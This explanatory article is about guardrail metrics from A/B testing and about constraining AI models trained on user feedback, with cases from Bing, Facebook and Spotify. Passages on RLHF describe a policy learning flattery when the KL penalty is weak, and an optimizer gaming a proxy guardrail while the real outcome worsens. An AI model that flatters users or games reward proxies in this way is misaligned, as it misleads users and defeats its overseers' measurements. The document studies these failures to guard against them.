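# Guardrail metrics from A/B testing as constraints on training models from user feedback

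## A/B tests, guardrail metrics and training on user feedback

An A/B test is an experiment on the live users of a website, app or other software. The company randomly assigns users to the current version of the product (A) or a changed version (B), then compares what the two groups do. The comparison includes guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not worsen by more than a stated amount, even if it achieves its goal. Web companies have long used guardrail metrics to decide which changes to keep. Some of them now also train AI models on their users' behaviour. For example, they reward a chatbot when its answers get a thumbs-up, or a video feed when people come back the next day. These measures can also rise for bad reasons, which raises the question of whether guardrail metrics could limit what such a model learns.

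### What an A/B test measures

Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, give an example of what goes wrong without random assignment. Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users run into more errors and are also the least likely to leave, not because crashes keep customers. Random assignment splits heavy and light users about evenly between the two groups, so any remaining difference comes from the change being tested or from chance.

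To account for chance, experimenters calculate beforehand how many users they need, then run a significance test on the results. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (Auer, Ros and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, repeats an approximate formula in which an effect half as large takes four times as many users to detect. An experiment big enough to detect a large rise in sales may therefore be far too small to detect a slight loss in another metric.

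*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but base the release decision on only a handful. The success metric measures what the change should improve. Guardrail metrics are weak evidence of whether the change succeeded, but the team does not want to harm them much. The paper's example is page load time. Almost any new feature makes a page slightly heavier, so teams expect a small delay but generally refuse a large one. The largest loss a company will accept in a guardrail metric is called the non-inferiority margin. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* combines success and guardrail metrics into one explicit rule for releasing a change.

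Page load time is a guardrail against almost any kind of carelessness. A counter-metric is more specific. The team picks it because it should get worse if the success metric rises in the wrong way. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes a case at Airbnb, where a team that wanted more bookings tried leaving the house rules off the checkout page. Bookings went up and review ratings went down, presumably because guests arrived without knowing what they had agreed to. Bookings can rise because a page helps people find a suitable home or because it hides the reasons not to book. The team can use ratings to tell these cases apart, at least partly, so ratings work as a counter-metric here.

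Airbnb reviews experiments that trip a guardrail before deciding whether to stop them. Its data scientist Tatiana Xifara explained in InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) that the system refers an experiment to the affected teams if a metric falls by more than a set percentage. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, it refers any statistically significant fall, however small. Another rule requires enough users for a precise estimate, so that an experiment cannot pass just because it was too small to detect a fall. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about five.

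### Training on user signals

A chatbot or recommender can also learn directly from user behavior, without an engineer proposing each change. The usual method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The adapted version gets these preferences from users instead of the paid annotators used in the original.

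The company first chooses a signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work on Meta's AI assistant, list several candidates in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Engineers then label each logged response 1 if it drew the signal and 0 if it did not.

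From these labels they train the reward model. It reads a conversation and a response and predicts how likely the signal is. Annotators' data usually take another form, a choice between two responses to the same prompt, and there the common approach gives each response a score $r$ and sets

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance that people prefer response A is 50% when both responses have equal scores and about 88% when A's score is 2 points higher. Training on either kind of data produces a model that can score responses no user has seen.

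The next step is to train the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing a response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the model is changed to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Training repeats this many times. For a recommender, the response is a video or a song, but the logic is the same. No live users take part. The reward model stands in for all of them, so its mistaken ratings shape the policy as much as its accurate ones.

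### The KL penalty

For that reason engineers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity that training maximizes, in the form that Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

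Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response drawn from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy shifts toward responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

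The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of each response under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model answers some prompt plainly 90% of the time and with flattery 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy flatters 23% of the time. With the same reward model, lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the trained policy flatters 86% of the time.

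According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the KL penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, so that its scores remain meaningful. Outside that region, the policy risks overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the outcome it stood for gets worse. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) says the penalty prevents incoherent output but also limits how far a model can improve, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that got better results without a KL term.

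The penalty for departing from the reference model is an imprecise guardrail because it applies to every kind of departure. It penalizes an unusually honest answer as much as an equally unusual flattering one. A company worried about one particular harm would rather limit that harm directly.

### The constrained problem

Such a limit is easy to write down. Let $J_0(\pi)$ be the average success measure under policy $\pi$, for example the share of responses that get a thumbs-up. Let $J_1,\dots,J_n$ be the guardrail metrics, all defined so that higher is better. Let $\pi_0$ be the current model and $m_i$ the margin on guardrail $i$. The task is then

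$$\max_{\pi}\; J_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\;\ge\; J_i(\pi_0)-m_i\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,n$$

The goal is to maximize the success measure using only policies that leave every guardrail metric no more than its margin below the baseline. This constraint is nearly the same as the guardrail in an A/B test. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses the same inequality to screen rules for advertising auctions before launch. One of its guardrails requires a new rule to retain at least 97% of the baseline's clicks and conversions, with each conversion counted as ten clicks. In reinforcement learning, the inequality is part of the theory of constrained Markov decision processes. Textbooks usually write it as a cost that must stay under a budget, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

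A training algorithm cannot easily work with an inequality, so the standard method turns it into an adjustable penalty. Each constraint gets a weight $\lambda_i\ge 0$, its Lagrange multiplier, and the constraints join the objective in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_0(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\big[J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_0)+m_i\big]$$

The bracket is the room left on guardrail $i$: positive while the policy meets the constraint, negative while it violates it. Training alternates between two moves. It changes the policy so as to raise $\mathcal{L}$ with the multipliers held still, and then it changes each multiplier by

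$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda_i-\eta\,\big[J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_0)+m_i\big]\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an update of this kind, with an upper limit on the multiplier as well. A violated constraint makes its multiplier grow, and a constraint with room to spare lets it shrink, though never below zero. Bista calls the multiplier a learned price of violation.

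In a hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to earn thumbs-up ratings and sets one guardrail, the share of answers that are factually correct. The current model gets 90% of answers right and the margin is one percentage point, so the floor is 89%. The multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5 per point.

| Round | λ while the policy trains | Correct answers afterwards | Room above the floor | New λ |
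|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86% | −3 points | 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 88% | −1 point | 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 89.5% | +0.5 points | 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 |

In round 1 the multiplier is zero, so errors carry no penalty and training favors any change that raises thumbs-up. In round 2 a change that adds one point of thumbs-up and loses one point of accuracy lowers the Lagrangian by half a point (1 − 1.5), so training moves away from it. By round 3 the multiplier is high enough to bring accuracy back above the 89% floor, and the multiplier begins to fall again. If accuracy had never dropped below 89%, the multiplier would have stayed at zero and the guardrail would not have affected training.

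The policy broke the constraint in two of the three rounds. Such violations are normal. Bista warns that these methods do not prevent them while the multiplier is still adjusting, and that the methods can oscillate. A multiplier that reacts too slowly lets violations continue, while one that reacts too sharply makes the policy overcautious.

The alternative is to choose fixed weights by hand, which *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes as common practice in fine-tuning large models. An engineer who does this decides that a point of accuracy is worth, say, 1.2 points of thumbs-up, and sees the resulting accuracy only after training. With a constraint, the engineer instead sets a minimum accuracy of 89% and finds out how much thumbs-up must be given up to reach it. A minimum is easier to justify, since people who can't say what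 a point of accuracy is worth may still know the lowest level they would accept. Girgis and colleagues also score each constraint as simply broken or kept, which makes the limits easier to understand because each can be stated as a rate, such as "broken in at most 1% of runs".

Their experiments also revealed a problem with GRPO, a popular training method that samples several answers to one prompt and rates each relative to the others, dividing by the spread of the group's scores. If the reward and penalties are added together before that division, changing one multiplier alters the spread, which changes the effective weight of every other component. Rescaling each component separately before adding them avoided this, and the constraints held more steadily.

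### Launch gate, training constraint, watched metric

The same company could use its accuracy measurement in two other ways. If it trained for thumbs-up alone, found that the finished model got 86% right, and refused to release it, accuracy would be a launch gate. A launch gate keeps a bad model from users, but the team has to train again to get a better one. In the table above, accuracy was instead a training constraint, which shaped the model during training. If the company only displayed the 86% on a dashboard and nobody had to act on it, accuracy would be a watched metric.

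Real launch procedures mix these uses. In *AgentX* (2026), an automated system for running experiments on recommenders blocks any change that causes severe deterioration, refers moderate deterioration to people, and only monitors a further set of metrics. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central board set the acceptable loss and the level at which a launch stops. For non-negotiable metrics, such as server errors, the single worst result decides. For other cases it offers a weighted sum of the losses, so the choice between limits and weights also arises in launch decisions. At OpenAI in 2025, some safety tests could block a model's release, but the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more "to track overall progress", so even an excellent metric of that kind might not stop a release.

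### From the gate to the training loop

It is mathematically possible for a company to train a model using the guardrail metrics it already trusts for launch decisions as constraints, but the measurements are often not good enough for this.

An A/B test produces averages over users, such as each group's retention (the share of users still active after a set time). An average is enough to update a multiplier, because that update depends only on whether the policy as a whole is above or below the floor. Updating the policy itself requires a guardrail score for each response or conversation, because training has to make some responses more likely and others less likely. A half-point drop in retention does not identify which of several million responses drove people away.

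Another difficulty is that retention takes time to measure. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first using the assistant, whereas a training run took one to two days. If the three rounds in the table had used this retention measure instead of accuracy, with a new A/B test each time, they would have taken at least six weeks. A launch decision can wait two weeks for a result, but waiting that long between updates would make training very slow.

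Even when the outcome arrives, its cause may be impossible to identify. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) notes that retention follows many interactions and is hard to attribute to individual videos. A person may also come back for something unrelated to the last visit, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) argues that such a return should not be credited to earlier activity. Quicker signals have a milder form of this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's chat characters, reports that users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and react only to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on those reactions learns to prefer long answers over useful questions.

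Developers can train a second model to predict the slow guardrail from a single response, much as the reward model predicts a thumbs-up, and then use that prediction at every training step. But the policy then gets thousands of chances to find responses that keep the prediction high while the real measure falls. Ordinary product changes rarely put a guardrail under that kind of pressure. An optimizer will use up the whole margin on review ratings whenever doing so raises the success measure, while an engineer redesigning a checkout page doesn't search systematically for a design that does this.

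Companies have run into parts of this problem in web search, music, video feeds and chatbots, and researchers have studied other parts in simulations and on small models. Which guardrails still protect what they were meant to once a company trains a model against them, and what does the company have to measure to find out?

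## Bing and Facebook: choosing the metrics and misreading them

Microsoft once ran an A/B test on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report in *Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained* (2012) that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. This looked like a great success by the measures Bing's executives watched most closely. Their two long-term goals were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many teams had incentives to raise both. A team that looked only at these numbers would have released the bug to everyone.

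People whose first search failed tried again in different words, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked useful compared with such bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes in more money at first and then loses customers to its competitors.

### Why Bing preferred sessions per user

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries that Bing receives in a month into three factors:

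$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on Bing for 30 minutes. An A/B test can measure how often each person comes back (sessions per user) and how many searches they make each time (queries per session). It can't measure a change in the number of users, because the experimenters set the size of each group. More sessions per user is a good sign, since people who found what they wanted are likely to return. More queries per session often means people needed more attempts.

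Total queries can therefore rise even when users return less often. Kohavi and colleagues don't report how sessions changed during the bug, so this example uses invented numbers. Before a bad change, users average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. Afterward, they average 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries in each, or about 22 queries. Queries per user have risen by about 10%, while sessions per user have fallen by 2%.

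Queries per session would also make a poor target, even if Bing tried to lower it, because it falls both when people find the answer at once and when they give up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments. Kohavi and colleagues recommend looking for ways to increase revenue without reducing measures such as sessions per user, which makes revenue the success metric and sessions per user the guardrail.

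A second experiment at Bing produced a similar jump in revenue for a different reason. In their later book, Kohavi and colleagues describe a 2012 test of longer ad headlines, which within hours triggered an alert for suspiciously high revenue. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, but this gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience did not fall significantly. The longer headlines were the best money-making idea in Bing's history, yet a ranking by revenue per user alone would have placed the bug from the first experiment above them.

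### What to look for in a guardrail

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, list what a metric needs to be useful for judging experiments. It must be measurable while the experiment runs, sensitive and timely, and there must be reason to believe that it has a causal effect on long-term goals. They are describing the overall measure of success, but a guardrail needs the same properties. Missing real effects does more damage in a guardrail, where it lets harmful changes through, than in a success metric, where it leads the company to overlook some good ideas.

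Microsoft defines a sensitive metric as one with a high chance of detecting an effect when there is one. Sessions per user is rather insensitive. Most metrics become more precise as a test runs longer and more people enter it, but when Kohavi and colleagues followed sessions per user for 31 days, its precision hardly improved. The differences between users grew faster than the average, which cancelled the benefit of the larger sample. To detect a small drop in the metric, Bing had to put more users into the test each day.

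Metrics also have to respond within the length of an experiment. Customer lifetime value would be the ideal measure, but no experiment lasts that long. Even a quick metric such as sessions can miss harm that outlasts the test. In one Bing experiment, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behavior had still not fully recovered three months later. A two-week measurement would have recorded only part of the damage.

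The causal link to long-term value is the hardest property to check. A metric can correlate with loyalty without causing it, as crashes did in Office 365. A causal link is more plausible for sessions per user, but it is still partly an assumption. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better experience will eventually bring Bing more users, an effect they say a controlled experiment can't measure.

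A metric should also be hard to raise by doing something plainly bad. Revenue fails this test because a team can raise it by filling the site with ads. Recorded clicks fail it less obviously, because a team could satisfy a guardrail on them by making the site slower. Bing once added code that slightly slowed the site whenever a user clicked on a result, and recorded clicks went up even though people were not clicking more. The delay gave some browsers extra time to send the record of each click before they moved to the next page.

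Spotify's *Select metrics* uses a faster checkout as an example of a change that needs a counter-metric. It might lead people to buy things they regret, so the team should measure how many purchases customers return. Better recommendations might draw people away from search, so the team should measure how much people still use search. Counter-metrics work well for harms that somebody thinks of beforehand, but a company still needs a few general guardrails for the rest.

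### Misreadings that let a harmful change pass

The Bing bug involved the wrong metric. Dmitriev and colleagues collected cases at Microsoft where the metric was reasonable but the team could easily have misread it.

Ratios are a common source of trouble because they change when either number in them changes. The news site MSN moved a block of links up from near the bottom of its home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click-through rate, the share of times it appeared that led to a click, fell by 40% because the block appeared three times as often as before, frequently to people with little interest in it. Revenue rose, clicks on the page as a whole stayed level, and the team judged the change good.

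The ratio raised a false alarm here, but a ratio can also hide harm. Suppose a company uses complaints per message as the guardrail for a chatbot, and a new version gets people to send twice as many messages. If complaints rise by 50%, complaints per message fall by a quarter, and the guardrail seems to have improved. Dmitriev and colleagues advise showing both counts next to every ratio, which would reveal the rise in complaints.

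Teams also assume that a change is safe because a test found no statistically significant effect. In another MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about five percentage points either way, so the data were also compatible with a loss of several percent. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, although even a 0.5% change matters on a site of that size.

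Some gains are real but short-lived. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a one-time message suggesting that they add a favorite site to the new tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on the sites listed there rose by about 2%. Nearly all of the increase came from the visit in which the message appeared, with no detectable difference on later visits, a pattern known as a novelty effect. If the team had relied on the four-week average, it might have added many similar messages that interrupted people for no lasting benefit.

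In a more worrying case, Microsoft tested a change to the mail button on MSN's home page, making it open a mail program on the user's computer instead of the Outlook website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. Dmitriev and colleagues think confused users kept clicking in the hope that the old page would appear, then tried the neighboring button to see whether anything worked. The clicks fell quickly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early. Measures of retention and satisfaction had shown no significant change by then, so the usual guardrails would not have stopped the change. The improvement raised suspicion because it was so large that it seemed too good to be true.

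Averages can also combine groups that moved in opposite directions. Bing tested a new way of choosing and placing ads that was meant to raise revenue while showing about as many ads as before. Revenue rose by 2.3% and ads per page fell by 0.6%, but the fall came from pages that people reloaded by pressing the back button, where ads per page dropped by 2.3%. On the pages people saw first after typing a query, the number of ads rose by 0.3%. Microsoft cared more about those pages and concluded that the experiment had missed its goal. Dmitriev and colleagues often see the same thing with groups of users, for example when a feature helps most users but fails in one version of one browser.

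### Honest mistakes and gaming

A careful team that wants the right answer can still make any of these mistakes. It can also mistake noise for users getting used to a new feature, which Kohavi and colleagues say fooled them several times. The feature's numbers start out bad and improve over the next few days, usually because early results are very noisy and the running average drifts toward the true effect as data accumulate. One of the graphs they present shows a strong upward trend over four days in an experiment where both groups saw the same product. They could not find any experiment in which a significantly negative effect later became significantly positive because users had adapted.

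The people who built a feature also have reasons to hope for a particular result, and they often have many ways to look for it:

| What the team chooses after seeing data | Microsoft's example | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop | A two-week Bing test showed a significant gain after one week, and the owner wanted to stop | Every extra look at the data is another chance to catch a lucky moment |
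| When to continue | An Xbox test of advice for suspended players showed no fall in support calls after two weeks, and the owner wanted to run it longer | The team extends only the tests that disappointed it |
| Which users to count | Owners of failed experiments kept dividing the users into smaller groups until one showed a gain | With 20 independent groups and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% |
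| Which metric to report | A key Bing metric rose with a borderline significant result, which vanished in a repeat with twice the traffic | Among hundreds of metrics, some will rise by chance |

Searching through groups of users can turn up misleading gains that aren't due to chance. In a Bing test of a new ranking method, sessions per user rose both among people who saw extra links under a search result and among people who didn't, but did not change for all users combined. This happened because the new method showed the extra links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than the first group's average but more active than the second's, so moving them between groups raised both averages. A team that looked only at the two groups could have reported two significant gains.

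Dmitriev and colleagues describe such choices as very common mistakes and accuse nobody of cheating. A choice becomes gaming when a team makes it in order to change the result. The results look the same in both cases, so a company can't rely on spotting bad intentions. A team wants to find a significant improvement in its success metric, but it benefits from not finding significant harm to a guardrail. It can avoid finding harm by running a small test, stopping early, or reporting the group in which the harm was too small to detect.

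The same precautions work against both error and gaming. The company sets the length of the test, the groups and the metrics before the test starts, and somebody repeats any test with an important result. Bing routinely repeats tests in which a key metric improves. These precautions don't help if people improve the metric by changing the product itself, as a team at Bing could have done by making search worse. A model trained on the metric can do the same without anyone intending it.

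### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook went through something similar on a much larger scale. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe how this worked. Facebook gave points for each interaction with a post and ranked the feed to maximize the total, which it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as an angry face 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

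The points measured the amount of interaction, so a furious comment earned as many as a kind one. Publishers and political parties noticed, and one party in Poland told Facebook that the change had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. The new formula also favored posts that users reshared, and Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among these.

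It is unclear how much of the anger the formula caused. The parties were describing their own behavior, and BuzzFeed, an early complainant, had a business interest in reversing the change. Facebook's spokesman replied that research showed society had been growing more divided for decades before the platform existed. Still, the researchers' account fits the incentives well, and some of the evidence came from experiments. In early tests on civic and health topics, false content spread less when Facebook stopped rewarding posts for the further sharing they were likely to cause.

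In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many Facebook users also said that their feeds had become worse. Meanwhile, the number of daily users had mostly improved, and the decline in comments had slowed. The surveys measured something close to what Zuckerberg had promised, but they did not stop the change. Facebook only watched the survey results, while it used the interaction score to run the feed.

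### Engagement as a guardrail against safety changes

By 2020 the interaction score (MSI) was in effect also serving as a guardrail, with a reduction in harmful content as the success metric. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive posts, proposed wider removal of the reward for long chains of sharing. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

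The clearest example came later that year, when Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported on a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world and trained a model to predict the answers. It then moved posts that the model predicted were likely to be rated "bad" further down the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, as intended, but they also opened Facebook less often. This reduced the number of sessions, a metric that executives watched closely.

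An internal summary said the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team tried again with a weaker version, which covered more posts but moved each one down less. The weaker version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, denied that the company had shelved two other safety projects because they reduced use. Both statements are compatible with the internal summary, which indicates that a drop in sessions was one reason Facebook chose the weaker version.

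Bing and Facebook used almost the same guardrail. Bing limited revenue changes by their effect on sessions per user, and Facebook limited a safety change by its effect on how often people opened the app. The inequality from the previous section applies to both cases, because the company chooses which measure to improve and which to protect. Considering engagement when judging a safety change can be reasonable, since a filter that hid every post would eliminate harmful content but leave users nothing to see.

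The problem is how little loss Facebook would accept and how it set that limit. Zuckerberg spoke of a "material" tradeoff, and neither newspaper gives a number. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell or how many bad posts the stronger version removed, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. Facebook could accept a loss of engagement when its leaders thought the change was worth it. In 2018 Zuckerberg had announced that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and called that the right thing to do.

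Sessions are also a weaker sign of satisfaction at Facebook than at Bing. People open a search engine to find something and can easily use another if it fails. They may open a social media app because they enjoy it, or because they find it hard to stop. If a safety change reduces the second kind of visit, the fall in sessions is partly a benefit but would still be recorded as harm under the guardrail.

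### What the court documents add

Lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's parent company, have since made more internal messages public. School districts suing the company quoted many of them in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In one, an employee wrote that "optimizing for sessions just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". In another, an employee complained that survey measures did not compete on equal terms with behavioral measures such as sessions. Meta opposed unsealing the documents, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025). The plaintiffs chose these extracts to support their case and often left words out, but Meta's own expert on algorithms agreed that its ranking systems pursue user engagement.

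The filing also describes a difficulty with placing a guardrail inside a ranking system. Limiting the harm in each post does not limit the harm in the whole feed. Meta's system scores each post separately by adding up weighted predictions of how the user will respond, then shows the post with the highest score. Separate models check whether a post breaks the rules. A teenager can therefore receive a long run of dieting tips that are each acceptable but together do harm. Meta's expert called this a serious problem that moderation policies could not solve by themselves.

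In a related case brought by 29 states, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an employee who worried that driving sessions "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". Meta argued that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis and that the states had not shown harm from the disputed features. The judge left those questions for trial. She had also limited the harmful design claims to a few features, such as appearance filters and tools for restricting time, which did not include the ranking formula. Ortutay's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026) reports that former engineering director Arturo Béjar testified at the August trial that Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them. Meta rejected the claims,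 and ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that it settled with states.

A finding in the court's order suggests that sessions may be a poor guide even to Meta's own long-term interests. In a 2023 Instagram presentation, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. The survey can't show that the interference made them leave, but the presentation described problematic use as a cause of losing users. A change that reduced such use could lower sessions during a two-week test and still keep more people on Instagram over the following years.

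## Spotify: the statistics of a guardrail decision

Zuckerberg ruled out a "material" loss in Facebook's interaction score but didn't say how large a loss would be material. At Spotify, a team that wants firm evidence from a guardrail must choose the largest loss it will accept, called the margin, before the experiment starts. The margin determines which results pass and how many users the team needs.

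### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

A team can test a guardrail in two ways. With an inferiority test, it looks for evidence of harm and releases the change if it finds none. With a non-inferiority test, it looks for evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin $m$, and releases the change only if it finds that evidence. Let $\delta$ be the true effect on a metric where higher is better, $\hat\delta$ the measured effect and $SE$ its standard error.

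| | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | $\delta\ge 0$ (no harm) | $\delta\le -m$ (too much harm) |
| Result that overturns it | $\hat\delta+1.645\,SE<0$ | $\hat\delta-1.645\,SE>-m$ |
| The change passes if | the assumption survives | the data overturn the assumption |

The factor 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly rejecting the assumption to 5%. In the non-inferiority test, a change whose true loss equals the margin therefore has a 5% chance of passing. The values $\hat\delta-1.645\,SE$ and $\hat\delta+1.645\,SE$ are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so a team can read the results of both tests from one interval.

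Suppose Spotify tests a new home screen, with podcast listening as a guardrail and a margin of 1%, the largest loss it will accept. Podcast listening falls by 0.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 1.8% to a gain of 0.6%. The interval includes zero, so the inferiority test finds no significant harm and the change passes. It also includes losses greater than 1%, so the change fails the non-inferiority test. The data are too imprecise to show whether the new screen is safe, so the result depends on whether the test requires evidence of harm to block a change or evidence of safety to pass it.

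A small experiment produces a wide interval, which makes an inferiority test easier to pass and a non-inferiority test harder. A team that wants to release its feature can therefore benefit from a small sample under an inferiority test, but has a reason to recruit enough users under a non-inferiority test.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. With a very large sample, the interval might run from a loss of 0.7% to a loss of 0.1%. In that case the home screen has almost certainly done some harm, but less than the margin, so it fails the inferiority test and passes the non-inferiority test.

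Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests when a treatment is cheaper or gentler than the usual one and only has to be about as good. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial's margin was 8 percentage points. The main outcome was 0.1 points worse, with a 90% interval from 3.8 points better to 3.9 points worse. The trial demonstrated non-inferiority because the whole interval was within the margin.

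In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Spotify data scientist Mårten Schultzberg recommends the non-inferiority test but lets new teams start with the simpler test, which needs no margin and no extra users. Almost all teams switch to the non-inferiority test within a year. He thinks much of the benefit comes from having to discuss how much of one metric the company would give up for another.

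### Spotify's decision rule

Schultzberg and his colleagues Sebastian Ankargren and Mattias Frånberg set out Spotify's full rule in 2024. It has four types of metric, and a change must meet the condition for each type:

| Type | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one success metric improves significantly |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test |
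| Deterioration | Minutes of music, minutes of podcasts, share of users with a crash | No metric shows significant harm in an inferiority test |
| Quality | Number of users in each group | No test shows that the experiment itself is faulty |

In this example, the podcast guardrail protects against a change that merely moves listening from podcasts to music. The quality test compares the sizes of the two groups with the planned split, because a mismatch suggests the experiment lost or misassigned some users.

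Podcast minutes get both a non-inferiority test and an inferiority test, and the second protects against a margin that is too wide. A team could choose a margin of 5% and pass the non-inferiority test despite a real loss of 3%. In a large experiment, the inferiority test would probably detect that loss and block the release. Spotify also applies inferiority tests to a few important business metrics in every experiment. The team doesn't have to set margins for these, but the protection is weaker than with a non-inferiority test, because a lack of evidence for harm doesn't show that a change is safe.

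### Why more guardrails need more users

An experimenter can mistakenly release a change that doesn't work or does too much harm (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Power is the chance of accepting a good change.

The more success metrics a test has, the more likely a useless change is to look good on at least one of them by chance. With eight independent metrics and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false gain is 34%. Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics, a method known as the Bonferroni correction.

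Guardrails don't need this correction because a change has to pass all of them. A change that truly reduces podcast listening by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing the podcast guardrail by mistake, and it can't reach users otherwise. Adding a guardrail on page speed might block the change for another reason, but it can't raise that 5% chance.

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, also argues that mistakenly passing a guardrail does no damage if the success metric has really improved, because releasing the change is then correct. That goes too far, since a change can increase music listening and still damage podcasts. The podcast guardrail already limits the chance of mistakenly passing such a change to 5%, so his conclusion that teams should correct only for the success metrics holds without this argument. In his example, with two success metrics and ten guardrails,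 a team that corrects for all twelve must test each metric at a significance level of about 0.4%. A team that corrects only for the success metrics tests those at 2.5%, so it can detect smaller improvements with the same number of users.

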